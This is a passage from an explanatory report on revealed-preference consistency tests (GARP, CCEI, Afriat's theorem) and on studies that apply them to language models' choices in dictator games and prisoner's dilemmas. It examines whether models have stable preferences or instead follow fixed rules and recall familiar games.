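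Each task gives the chooser a *budget line*, the set of outcomes she can reach by using all her tokens. Suppose she has 100 tokens, each worth 1 point to her or 2 to the other player. She can choose any outcome on the line from (100, 0) to (0, 200), where the first number is her own points. The exchange rate, here 2, sets the slope of the line. Andreoni and Miller use the inverse, the points the chooser loses for each point the other player gains, and call it the relative price of giving.

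### From choices to GARP

An outcome is *directly revealed preferred* to another if the chooser picked it when she had enough tokens for either. The preference is strict if the other outcome would have left her with spare tokens, because she could have used them to give both players more points than that outcome did.

Direct comparisons can form a chain. If she chose X when she could afford Y, and Y when she could afford Z, then X is *indirectly revealed preferred* to Z, even if no single task offered both. GARP rules out choices that contradict these preferences. If X is revealed preferred to Y, directly or through a chain, then X must have cost at least her full budget when she chose Y.

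Suppose a chooser has 100 tokens in each of two tasks, with the values swapped between them.

| Task | Value of a token | Tokens kept and passed | Outcome (self, other) | Cost of this outcome in the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to self or 2 to the other | 90 and 10 | 90, 20 | 90/2 + 20/1 = 65 tokens |
| B | 2 to self or 1 to the other | 10 and 90 | 20, 90 | 20/1 + 90/2 = 65 tokens |

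In task A, she could have bought (20, 90) for 65 tokens and used the remaining 35 to give both players more. She chose (90, 20) instead, which revealed that she strictly preferred it. In task B, she revealed the opposite preference in the same way. No stable ranking can put each outcome above the other, so her choices violate GARP. They are also intuitively odd, since she passed 10 tokens when giving was cheap and 90 when it was expensive.

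The reasoning assumes that a chooser always wants more points, which isn't true of everyone. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 students extra tasks with a fixed division, such as 10 points for the student and 130 for the recipient, and let them choose how much each point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Eight students chose less than the maximum at least once, which reduced both their own payment and the recipient's. An ordinary GARP test might give the wrong result for a chooser like this, even if their preferences are stable.

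### How bad is a violation?

GARP either holds or fails, so researchers usually add the CCEI to measure how serious a failure is. They shrink every budget to a fraction e and count an outcome as affordable only if it fits within the smaller budget. The CCEI is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear (strictly, the upper limit of the values that work). In the example, each outcome costs 65 of the other task's 100 tokens. At e = 0.65, each outcome uses exactly the whole reduced budget, so neither preference is strict, the contradiction disappears, and the CCEI is 0.65.

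A milder version of the same behaviour scores much higher. If the chooser passes 30 tokens in task A and 70 in task B, the outcomes are (70, 60) and (60, 70). Each outcome could be reached with 95 of the 100 tokens in the other task, so the CCEI is 0.95. Andreoni and Miller use 0.95 as their threshold for acceptable consistency, as the economist Hal Varian suggested, but they acknowledge that there is no natural cut-off.

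The CCEI depends only on the worst contradiction, so one careless answer among 25 can lower it as much as many careless answers. The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of the tasks that together satisfy GARP, which in the example is one task out of two. The money pump index is the share of the chooser's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting her contradictory preferences, which in the example is 70 tokens out of 200, or 35 percent.

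GARP can fail even when the CCEI is 1. Suppose the chooser picks equal payoffs of (66.7, 66.7) in task A but (20, 90) in task B. Her first choice reveals that she strictly prefers the equal outcome to (20, 90). The equal outcome costs exactly 100 tokens in task B, so her second choice reveals that she likes (20, 90) at least as much, and GARP fails. But if the budgets shrink at all, she can no longer afford the equal outcome in task B and the contradiction disappears, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proves that these exact ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws the prices independently from continuous distributions and the chooser always uses her whole budget.

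Ties mattered in Andreoni and Miller's experiment because it used round numbers. Eighteen of the 176 students violated GARP, but an arbitrarily small change in choices would have removed the violation for 14 of them. Only three students had a CCEI below 0.95.

### What Afriat's theorem guarantees

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is all that utility maximisation requires of data like these. Let xₜ be the outcome chosen in task t, Mₜ the number of tokens, and cₜ(x) the number of tokens that any outcome x would cost in that task. Afriat's theorem says that three statements are equivalent:

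1. The choices satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of tasks s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(cₜ(xₛ) − Mₜ).
3. There is a continuous, concave and increasing utility function for which every choice is the best one the chooser could afford.

We can read uₜ as the utility of the outcome chosen in task t, and λₜ as the utility of one more token there. The inequality then says that an outcome which would have cost fewer tokens must have lower utility. In the example of (90, 20) and (20, 90), the two inequalities are

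u_B ≤ u_A − 35λ_A and u_A ≤ u_B − 35λ_B

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −35(λ_A + λ_B), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Suppose the chooser passes half her tokens in both tasks, for outcomes of (50, 100) and (100, 50). Each outcome would cost 125 tokens in the other task, so the inequalities hold with both u values at 0 and both λ values at 1. The theorem also gives a utility function built from these numbers. Ignoring a constant, it equals the poorer player's points plus half the richer player's. Someone who ranked outcomes this way could have made both choices, but so could someone who ranked them by the product of the two payoffs, or a model that had learned to answer "half".

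The theorem therefore shows that some well-behaved utility function fits the choices, but not that the chooser consulted one, or which one. Krishnamurthy (2025) points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that if any increasing utility function fits a finite set of choices, a continuous and concave one does too, so the data can never show that the chooser's real preferences lack those properties.

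Andrews stresses that once a model's choices satisfy GARP, no other test of the same choices can show that they are inconsistent with utility maximisation. So if a fixed answer passes, a more sophisticated consistency check on the same data won't reveal that the model is giving a fixed answer rather than acting on preferences.

### Simple rules that always pass

Many fixed answers do pass. The next table applies three rules to tasks A and B.

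| Rule | Outcome in A | Outcome in B | What the rule maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass half the tokens | 50, 100 | 100, 50 | The product of the two payoffs |
| Keep everything | 100, 0 | 200, 0 | The chooser's own payoff |
| Equalise the payoffs | 66.7, 66.7 | 66.7, 66.7 | The smaller of the two payoffs |

The first entry in the last column is easy to check. Suppose there are M tokens, each worth h points to the chooser or g to the other player. If she keeps k of them, the product of the payoffs is

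hk × g(M − k) = hg × k(M − k)

The values h and g only multiply the whole expression, so the best k is M/2 whatever they are. Economists call this a *Cobb-Douglas* utility function, whose defining feature is that the chooser spends a constant share of her budget on each good. The earlier logarithmic dictator, who gives away the same share of any sum, has one too. Passing 20 or 90 percent of the tokens every time also fits a Cobb-Douglas function, with different weights on the two players.

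All three rules satisfy GARP for any number of tasks and any token values. Each rule picks the affordable outcome with the highest value of some fixed quantity, such as the smaller payoff. No other affordable outcome can have a higher value, and any that would have left tokens over must have a lower one. The quantity therefore never rises along a chain of revealed preferences, so the chain can't end at an outcome strictly better than the first.

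These rules are common among people. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 40 students kept everything in every task, 25 always equalised the payoffs, and 11 gave each token to whichever player would get more points from it, which maximises the total. Together they were 43 percent of the sample. Andreoni and Miller interpret each of these students as having one of three standard utility functions, but each could also have been following a short instruction.

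Other evidence also suggests that people use such rules. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 302 supermarket customers divide money between themselves and someone else in one task, and between two risky assets in another. In each task, about a quarter of them always chose a near-even split when prices were similar. Of those who did so in the risk task, 45 percent also did so in the social task, compared with 20 percent of the others. The researchers think this overlap more likely comes from a shared rule of thumb than from a link between attitudes to risk and attitudes to other people, though their data can't rule out such a link.

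GARP can detect inconsistency in a model's choices, but not a simple fixed rule. A model that answered "half" without reading the token values would get a perfect score.

### Budget lines that cross, and the odds of passing by luck

GARP can detect inconsistent choices only if budget lines cross, so that each task offers outcomes the other doesn't. If a researcher changes the number of tokens but not their values, as in an experiment on stakes, the budget lines are parallel, and the outcomes of a larger task are never affordable in a smaller one. A dictator could then pass 90 percent of 10 tokens, none of 100 and half of 1,000 without violating GARP.

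Stephen Bronars proposed the standard way to measure how demanding a set of tasks is. The researcher simulates choosers who pick a random point on every budget line, with all points equally likely, and counts how many violate GARP. For tasks A and B, we can calculate the probability of a violation exactly. A violation requires the chooser to keep more than two thirds of her tokens in task A and fewer than one third in task B. A random chooser does each with probability 1/3, so she fails with probability only 1/9, and passing this two-task test would tell us very little.

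A consistency test is better at detecting random choices when it includes more tasks. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 random choosers and found that 78.1 percent violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) with eight tasks and 94.7 percent with eleven. With the 25 tasks that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, 99.9 percent of random choosers violated it, so uniformly random answers are very unlikely to produce a consistent set of choices.

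A test can be good at detecting random choice and still fail to detect a fixed rule. Andreoni and Miller recognised a related weakness. If all subjects choose only the ends of the budget lines, their choices reveal little about consistency, whatever the result of the Bronars calculation. They therefore also simulated choosers by drawing each answer at random from the real students' answers to that task. Of these simulated choosers, 76.4 percent failed with eight tasks and 85.7 percent with eleven. If every student had passed half her tokens every time, all the simulated choosers would have done the same, and the failure rate would have been zero.

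Chen and colleagues' supermarket study used a test that makes this comparison within one person's choices. The test keeps the budget lines but shuffles the shares the person allocated to each player between tasks, then checks how often the shuffled choices score higher than the real ones. If fewer than 5 percent do, the person is classified as an approximate utility maximiser. By this standard, 79 percent of the customers qualified in the social task. Researchers applying this test to language models should also count ties. If a model always passes half, shuffling changes nothing, so every shuffled set ties with the original at a perfect score. Ties would also reveal a model that keeps everything, but probably not one that equalises payoffs, since its token shares vary between tasks.

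### How giving responds to the exchange rate

The most direct way to look for a constant share is to plot the share of tokens passed against the exchange rate. The table shows both for Andreoni and Miller's students, using their published averages. Only the 34 students in the last session saw the tasks marked with an asterisk.

| Value of a token (self, other) | Exchange rate | Tokens to divide | Average share passed (percent) |
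|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 0.25 | 40* | 9 |
| 3, 1 | 0.33 | 40 | 20 |
| 2, 1 | 0.5 | 60 / 75 | 21 / 21 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 60 / 80* / 100 | 24 / 17 / 23 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 60 / 75 | 32 / 30 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 40 | 32 |
| 1, 4 | 4 | 40* | 37 |

On average, the students passed more of their tokens when the recipient got more from each one. But the averages combine very different people. A student who equalises payoffs passes fewer tokens as the exchange rate rises, because the recipient then needs fewer tokens to receive the same payoff as the student, while a student who keeps everything passes none at any rate.

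In their study of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Chen and colleagues measured the response differently, using the rank correlation between the ratio of the two payoffs and the ratio of their prices. A value of −1 means that whenever one player's points become relatively cheaper, that player gets relatively more of them. This check can detect a model that responds erratically to prices, but not one that ignores them when it divides the tokens. If a model always passes half the tokens, the recipient's payoff still rises relative to the chooser's in proportion to the exchange rate, because each token becomes worth more to the recipient. The correlation is then a perfect −1.

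The size of the response is more informative than its rank correlation. For a widely used family of utility functions, which includes the Cobb-Douglas function, the choices satisfy

other's payoff / own payoff = C × rˢ

where r is the exchange rate, C reflects how much weight the chooser puts on the other player, and s measures how strongly she responds to r. Dividing both sides by r gives the ratio of tokens passed to tokens kept, which is C × rˢ⁻¹. An equaliser has s = 0. A chooser with a constant token share has s = 1. One with s above 1 shifts tokens towards the player who gets more from them.

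Andreoni and Miller estimated s for the students who didn't follow one of the three exact rules. It was about 2.6 for those closest to selfishness, 0.7 for those closest to equal payoffs and 3.0 for those closest to maximising the total payoff. All three groups therefore changed their token shares when the exchange rate changed, rather than giving a fixed percentage.

Subjects who respond weakly to prices can also violate GARP. In *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016) adjusted the prices in their data until the choices satisfied GARP. For most subjects, this meant making the prices less extreme, as if these subjects had treated very high and very low prices as closer to the middle than they were.

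If a model's estimated s is 1, it could have a Cobb-Douglas preference or a fixed answer of "half". More budget lines of the same kind won't distinguish the two, because both predict the same choice on all of them. Changing the starting points could. Suppose the recipient in task A already has 60 points before the division. A player who maximises the product of the final payoffs should now keep 65 tokens and pass 35, for an outcome of (65, 130), while a model with the fixed answer would still pass 50. Passing 50 wouldn't be conclusive evidence of a fixed answer, though, since a player might care only about the points divided in the experiment.

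### The same task in different words

A stable ranking of outcomes should also stay the same when the researcher describes the outcomes differently. Andrews suggests writing the formal problem first, producing several descriptions of it, and checking the model's answers to all of them together, so that violations caused by a change of wording count against the model. He advises keeping the model's assigned role the same within each set of descriptions, because an economist and a parent may want different things. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes coherence about economic content from invariance to features that make no economic difference.

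One such feature is the order in which the prompt lists the players. A model might always assign 90 tokens to the player listed first. If the prompt always lists the chooser first, the model keeps 90 percent of the tokens in every task and its CCEI is 1. If the prompt always lists the recipient first, the model passes 90 percent and its CCEI is again 1. But the combined answers to tasks A and B under both orders include (90, 20) in task A with the chooser first and (20, 90) in task B with the recipient first. These are the contradictory choices from the first example, and the combined CCEI is 0.65.

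The wording of prices can also affect consistency. The budget line is the same whether 1 token buys 2 points or 1 point costs half a token, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency fell considerably when Chen and colleagues switched from the first wording to the second.

Testing the combined answers can miss a change between descriptions, because GARP allows ties. If a model keeps 90 tokens under one description of task A and 10 under another, both outcomes use exactly 100 tokens, so neither choice reveals a strict preference. The two answers alone satisfy GARP with a CCEI of 1. A model whose fixed answer is "half" might pass half the tokens when the prompt is about tokens, and choose equal payoffs when the prompt lists the same outcomes in points. Its combined answers to tasks A and B would still satisfy GARP, so the researcher would notice the change only by comparing its answers to each task across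 the two descriptions.

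## How consistent are models when the price of giving changes?

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo divided 100 points between itself and an anonymous player. Like the tokens in Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the points could be worth different amounts to each player. Each point was worth between 10 cents and a dollar to the model and a separately drawn amount in the same range to the other player, so the exchange rate could range from 0.1 to 10. The researchers asked for 25 divisions in a row and repeated the series 100 times. They also had the model divide points between two risky assets, between money today and money in a month, and between meat and tomatoes.

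At temperature 0, the 100 series differed mainly in their randomly drawn prices, so they are more like one subject tested on many budget lines than like 100 separate subjects. For comparison, the researchers gave the same tasks to a representative sample of 347 Americans, each of whom saw one of three versions. One person in 30 received a bonus, which usually depended on a randomly chosen decision.

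The next table gives the results for the standard version. The share of people satisfying GARP is calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Points divided between | Model: series satisfying GARP (percent) | People satisfying GARP (percent) | Model: average CCEI | People: average CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self and another player | 81 | 52 | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Two risky assets | 95 | 61 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
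| Today and in a month | 89 | 79 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 92 | 43 | 0.999 | 0.963 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than people in every domain. It violated GARP most often when it divided money with another player, but an average CCEI of 0.997 means most of these violations were tiny.

### How giving moved with the exchange rate

A model that always passed half its points would also score 1, so the divisions themselves matter more than the score. Chen and colleagues summarised them with a utility function over the chooser's payoff x and the other player's payoff y:

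U = [αxᵖ + (1 − α)yᵖ]^(1/p)

The weight α is 1 for a purely selfish chooser and 0.5 for one who weighs both players equally. The parameter p measures how willing she is to trade one player's money for the other's. At p = 1 she cares only about the weighted total, and at p = 0 she passes a constant share of her points. As p becomes more negative, she cares more about equality. In the notation of the previous section, s = 1/(1 − p) and C = ((1 − α)/α)ˢ.

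For the model, α was 0.512 and p was 0.520, while for people α was 0.735 and p was 0.330. The table shows the share of points that a chooser with these values would pass.

| Exchange rate | Model (percent passed) | People (percent passed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 13 |
| 1 | 48 | 18 |
| 2 | 66 | 23 |
| 4 | 80 | 30 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was more generous than the average person and responded more strongly to the exchange rate. It passed more points when each point was worth more to the other player, so it was not simply answering "half".

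### One rule for four domains

A different fixed rule, dividing the points in proportion to what a point is worth to each player, fits these numbers well. If a point is worth 80 cents to the model and 20 cents to the other player, an exchange rate of 0.25, the model would keep 80 points and pass 20. The ratio of points passed to points kept would always equal the exchange rate, so the model would pass 50 percent at a rate of 1 and 80 percent at a rate of 4.

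This rule is also the exact solution to a maximisation problem. If a point is worth h to the chooser and g to the other player, and she keeps k of her 100 points, the sum of the square roots of the two payoffs is

√(hk) + √(g(100 − k))

The sum is largest when k/(100 − k) = h/g, which is the proportional rule. A model that follows the rule therefore satisfies GARP, and fitting the utility function to its choices gives α = 0.5 and p = 0.5.

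Chen and colleagues' estimates for GPT-3.5 Turbo are close to these values in all four domains.

| Points divided between | Model: α | Model: p | People: α | People: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self and another player | 0.512 | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.330 |
| Two risky assets | 0.508 | 0.488 | 0.618 | 0.335 |
| Today and in a month | 0.504 | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.981 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.583 | 0.386 |

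People treated the four problems differently. They kept most of the money they could have shared, but moved almost all of their points to whichever date paid more. The model, by contrast, divided money between itself and a stranger in nearly the same way as it divided points between meat and tomatoes. Its preferences about strangers, risk, delay and food are unlikely to all be this similar. A simpler explanation is that the model habitually splits points in proportion to the two numbers in the question.

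In the social domain, both estimates differ from 0.5 by more than their statistical error, so the model departed from the rule at least sometimes. GARP can't distinguish the rule from a real preference, because someone who valued the square root of each person's payoff would make the same choices.

### The same prices in different words

Rewording the prices in the prompt helps separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues replaced sentences such as "every 1 point returns 0.8 dollars" with ones such as "every 1.25 points returns 1 dollar". Apart from rounding, the budget lines are the same, so a model with a stable ranking of payoffs must pick the same division under both wordings. The proportional rule relies on the stated value of one point, which the new wording doesn't give.

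The model's average CCEI in the social domain fell from 0.997 to 0.698, and 88 of the 100 series scored below 0.9. That average is about as low as that of simulated random choosers, which is about 0.72 judging by the gap the researchers report between them and the model in the standard version. In the other three domains, the model's score fell to between 0.88 and 0.90.

Its response to prices also reversed. The rank correlation between relative payoffs and relative prices had been −0.951 in the social domain, compared with −0.681 for people. With the new wording it was +0.267, so a player tended to receive relatively more money when money for that player became more expensive.

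GPT-3.5 Turbo's 25 answers under the new wording were inconsistent with each other, so no single preference ranking fits them well. If the model had one set of preferences for each wording, its answers under each wording would still satisfy GARP.

The model may have had stable preferences but been unable to work out which split would satisfy them. The new wording requires dividing by awkward numbers, and the prompt asked for only the answer. In the comprehension questions, where the model could write out its working, it correctly calculated that 90 points at 1.25 points per dollar come to 72 dollars. People also did worse with the new wording, but their average score across the four domains fell by only 0.027, while the model's fell by 0.154. Even if arithmetic was the problem, the high scores in the original version depended on wording that made a consistent answer easy to find.

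Chen and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to an even split when a task is unfamiliar, because the phrase "50-50 split" is so common in its training text. This can't fully explain the model's low score, because passing 50 points every time would give a perfect one. Equalising the payoffs by dividing the points in proportion to the new points-per-dollar rates would also give a perfect score. With rates of 1.25 and 5, for example, the model would keep 20 points and pass 80, and each player would get 16 dollars. The model must therefore have switched between rules or answered erratically.

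### Choosing from a list

In another version of the experiment, the model chose from 11 listed pairs of payoffs, which ranged from giving everything away to keeping everything. Its average CCEI in the social domain was 0.871, and a third of the series scored below 0.9.

Unlike the change of wording, a list removes some outcomes. Someone whose favourite division is missing must choose a nearby one, which can lower her consistency score even if her preferences are stable. But the list lowered people's average score across the four domains by only 0.009, compared with 0.147 for the model. Chen and colleagues found that the model chose the ends of the list much more often than it had chosen the ends of the budget line. Always choosing the same end would have been perfectly consistent, so the low scores came from switching between options in a way that no single ranking of the outcomes explains.

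The paper's sample answers to the comprehension questions show how much the question format could change the model's choice. All use the same budget line, with a point worth 80 cents to the model and 20 cents to the other player. In the standard version, the model said it would keep 80 points. With the prices restated, it said it would keep all 100. When it had to choose between $72 for itself with $2 for the other player and $40 for itself with $10 for the other player, it chose the second option for the sake of fairness, which is equivalent to keeping only 50 points. These are single examples, but the three answers describe quite different attitudes to the other player.

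The estimated weight on the model's own payoff barely changed, staying between 0.510 and 0.514, when Chen and colleagues told it to act as a young child, an elderly person, a woman, a man, or someone from a particular ethnic or educational group. Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 did not lower the consistency scores, though nearly 10 percent of the replies were unusable at a temperature of 1.

### Four newer models

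Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the social and risk tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model again made 25 decisions per series, with 100 series for each version of the procedure. The newest model is a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, so the results may not hold for 2026 models.

The table gives the average CCEI in the social domain.

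| Procedure | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| All 25 questions in one prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.756 | 0.889 |
| Choice from 21 listed divisions | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.936 | 0.916 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed almost perfectly consistent in all three versions. The two small models became much less consistent when they had to answer everything at once, and somewhat less consistent when they chose from a list. The larger models therefore did not show the weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo had shown with lists. GPT-3.5 Turbo was least consistent when the prices were restated, but this study did not restate them, so it is unknown whether the larger models would stay consistent in that case.

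Wang and colleagues recommend asking one question at a time and letting the model answer freely. This is closer to how people take part in experiments, but it also makes the small models look most consistent. Researchers testing whether a model has stable preferences should use the harder versions too.

When the researchers asked one question at a time, they kept the earlier questions and answers in the prompt, so a model could stay consistent by continuing the pattern it began with. The same is possible when all the questions are in one prompt, because a model writing its tenth answer can still draw on the previous nine. Sending each question in a separate call would be a stricter test. If the 25 answers still fitted one ranking, the model could not have produced that consistency by copying its earlier answers.

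The researchers also multiplied the value of a point by 10, 100 and 1,000 for both players. Qwen's average CCEI in the social domain fell to 0.991, 0.968 and 0.935, and in the risk domain it fell from 0.980 to 0.802 at the highest stakes. The other three models showed no substantial change. Curved utility could explain why a player's choices in a prisoner's dilemma change with the stakes, but it can't explain Qwen's lower scores. Each score compares decisions made at the same stakes, so a player with any stable ranking would score 1 at every level. A noisy player following the logit rule should, if anything, become more consistent as the stakes rise, because each mistake loses more. Qwen probably had trouble with the larger numbers themselves.

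Several other changes had little effect. Changing the temperature made no significant difference, nor did telling the models to answer as a member of a particular demographic group or occupation, even when the prompt listed the occupation's duties. Removing the worked example from the social prompt slightly raised GPT-4o's score and lowered those of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen.

The high scores could still come from a fixed rule. In a separate dictator game with 100 dollars, GPT-4o gave away 50 dollars in all 100 attempts. If it also passed 50 points in every budget task, it would score 1.000, the same score it got when all the questions were in one prompt.

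### Models with different goals

Horton and colleagues examined models' choices in six dictator games that Charness and Rabin had designed for people. Each game offered two ways to divide money, and across the games the chooser had to weigh their own payoff against equality and the joint total. In one game, 52 percent of the original human subjects chose 400 for each player over an alternative with a higher total.

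Without further instructions, Llama 3 70B tended to choose the division that was better for itself, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the one with the higher total. The researchers describe each model as consistent but different from the others. They did not apply GARP, and six choices between two options are a much weaker test than 25 budget lines. But the models played each game in a separate call, so they could not have stayed consistent by copying their previous answers.

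All four models also differed considerably from the human subjects, so they were not just reproducing the published results. They could still have learned a general rule such as "choose the larger total".

Horton and colleagues overrode these tendencies with a one-sentence instruction to care only about fairness, only about the total payoff, or only about the model's own payoff. The models followed the assigned goal almost perfectly. The main exception was a game in which the equal division was the spiteful choice, where Llama and DeepSeek failed to choose it even when told to care only about fairness. A model can therefore follow one ranking of outcomes closely within a prompt without having a ranking that persists across prompts.

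This helps to explain why roles can change a model's preferences without changing its consistency. If a prompt makes a model selfish instead of altruistic, its new choices can satisfy GARP just as well as the old ones. But according to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that specialist roles such as "economist" and "biotechnology expert" substantially lowered compliance with GARP. Wang and colleagues found no such effect with a list of occupations that included mathematician, so the effect may depend on the model, the task or the wording of the role.

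### Is dividing money between two players too easy?

Andrews notes that Chen and colleagues' tasks involve only two goods and fairly few budget lines, and suggests that GARP would be a more demanding test with more of both. A researcher can easily ask a language model for hundreds of decisions over many goods, which would exhaust a human subject.

The original study's design partly answers this criticism, because almost all random choosers fail its 25 tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 81 percent success rate in the social domain was therefore not luck, and Andrews accepts that the test had enough power for its purpose.

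When there are only two goods, any chain of choices that contradicts itself must include two choices that contradict each other directly. With three or more goods, choices can form a cycle, in which X is preferred to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if no two of them contradict each other directly. In a dictator game, this can happen only if the dictator divides money among herself and at least two other players.

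For the study's other power calculation, the researchers followed Andreoni and Miller and built artificial choosers by drawing 25 answers at random from the real ones. When they drew from different people's answers in the social domain, 99.8 percent of the artificial choosers violated GARP, compared with 48 percent of the real people. Each person's choices were much more consistent than a mixture of several people's. When the researchers drew from the model's answers, only 26 percent violated GARP, compared with 19 percent of the real series, so the 100 series were almost interchangeable. Either a single set of preferences shared by every copy of the model or the proportional rule would produce this result, and the calculation can't distinguish between them.

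### Five moral questions

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) applied a harder version of the test to 39 models, though with moral opinions instead of payoffs. The models rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 0 to 5, including that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if society benefits significantly, and that it is acceptable to risk harming a few people to save many.

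To create something like a budget, Seror restricted the combinations of answers. In one round, for example, the answers q₁ to q₅ had to satisfy

2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12

so agreeing one point more with the first statement meant agreeing two points less with the others. Other rounds gave the double weight to a different statement or measured the answers from a different starting point, such as complete agreement with everything. In each of 160 rounds, the model chose from 100 randomly drawn combinations that satisfied the restriction.

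Seror then compared each model's CCEI with the scores of 1,000 simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95 percent of the random choosers. They included versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B, as well as a Llama model with only about one billion parameters. If every model had answered at random, about two would have passed, so the result is unlikely to be chance. But beating 95 percent of random choosers is a much weaker standard than satisfying GARP.

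Some of those failures may be due to the design, because the 100 combinations on a list might not include the one a consistent model would most prefer. Seror did not require strict compliance for this reason. Other failures are easier to interpret. Several models chose "Option 1" in round after round, and one said its choice was random because it had no personal preferences. Always choosing the first option would earn a perfect score in a dictator task with options listed in order, but here the order was random, so a model that did this scored no better than chance.

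## Do models read the payoffs or recognise the game?

GPT-3.5 Turbo could convert points into dollars when Chen and colleagues asked it to, but it divided its points inconsistently once they stated the prices that way. Restating payoffs is evidently a different skill from using them to choose. A model can also ignore the payoffs, recognise a game from its training text and give that game's usual answer, and it might still restate the payoffs correctly when asked. Researchers have tried to test whether models use the payoffs or recognise the game by questioning them about the rules, swapping the payoffs of two actions, renaming the actions, and adding or removing roles.

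### Passing a comprehension test

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, questioned Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked for the highest payoff in a round, the payoff from a particular pair of moves, each player's move in an earlier round, and the points so far. The models answered most kinds of question correctly 80 to 100 percent of the time. Llama 2 did much worse on the points so far until the prompt included the running totals.

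Llama 2 then played 100 rounds against an opponent who always defected. Cooperating earns S instead of P in every round and never changes the opponent's behaviour. With the full history in its prompt, Llama 2 switched to defection after 5 to 10 rounds, as a selfish player should. It then gradually returned to cooperation, and after round 50 it always cooperated. An altruist might have cooperated throughout, but it is hard to find a ranking of outcomes that would make a player stop cooperating and then start again as evidence against the opponent accumulates.

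When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, Llama 2 kept defecting, although the payoffs were the same. Fontana and colleagues suspect that the model leans towards positive words such as "cooperate" and has trouble drawing conclusions from long prompts. This had not shown in its answers to the comprehension questions. The length of the history did not affect the behaviour of Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

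### Swapping "cooperate" and "defect"

To test more directly whether models use the payoffs, Ong swapped the consequences of the two actions. The payoffs are years in prison, so smaller numbers are better.

| Years in prison (you, other) | Standard table | Flipped table |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| You cooperate, other defects | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |
| You defect, other cooperates | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
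| Both defect | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

The flipped game is the original game with the words "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Both players serve one year if they both choose "defect" and three if they both choose "cooperate", so "defect" is the better move for the pair. A selfish player in a single round should choose "cooperate", which gets her three years instead of five if the other player chooses "cooperate", and none instead of one if he chooses "defect". Any player, selfish or generous, should switch words when the game is flipped, as long as her expectations about the other player's behaviour also follow the payoffs.

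GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo made the opening move of a repeated game under three prompts. The first named the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The second left out the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The third described a competition between X and Y with losses in dollars. The table shows the percentage of 20 runs in which the model chose "defect" or Y, first with the standard payoffs and then with the flipped ones.

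| Model | Game named | Name removed | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0 → 0 | 0 → 70 | 25 → 70 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0 → 0 | 0 → 35 | 5 → 100 |
| Mistral-Nemo, answering at once | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 90 |
| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | 0 → 0 | 10 → 15 | 11 → 75 |

Neither model ever adapted when the game was named. In the flipped version, Mistral-Nemo wrote that it would use "a strategy that tends to work well in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma", meaning tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation. GPT-4o also cited tit-for-tat. But in the flipped table, opening with "cooperate" exploits a partner who opens with the mutually better move.

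Removing the game's name changed GPT-4o's answers but not Mistral-Nemo's. GPT-4o adapted half as often when it reasoned first (7 runs versus 14), though chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 percent of the time. Ong takes the gap as a sign that reasoning can reinforce a presumption. With neutral wording, GPT-4o adapted most reliably when it reasoned, so reasoning doesn't generally make a model ignore the payoffs.

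One of GPT-4o's written answers shows how remembering a game can lead a model to misread the payoffs. GPT-4o recognised the prisoner's dilemma without being given its name. It correctly copied the results of mutual cooperation and mutual defection from the flipped rules, but took the other two outcomes from the standard game, where a lone defector goes free and a lone cooperator serves five years. Ong blames this mistake for the model's choice to cooperate. But in the table GPT-4o wrote, defecting gives a shorter sentence whatever the other player does, and both players do better if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Neither a selfish nor a generous player would cooperate given those payoffs, so the misreading alone can't explain the choice.

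A player with stable preferences could choose "cooperate" in both tables if she dislikes unequal sentences and expects the other player to choose "cooperate" whatever the payoffs. In the flipped table, she would then expect "cooperate" to give them three years each, and "defect" to give her five years and him none. The reasoning excerpts that Ong prints don't mention any such expectation about the other player, so recall of tit-for-tat is the simpler explanation.

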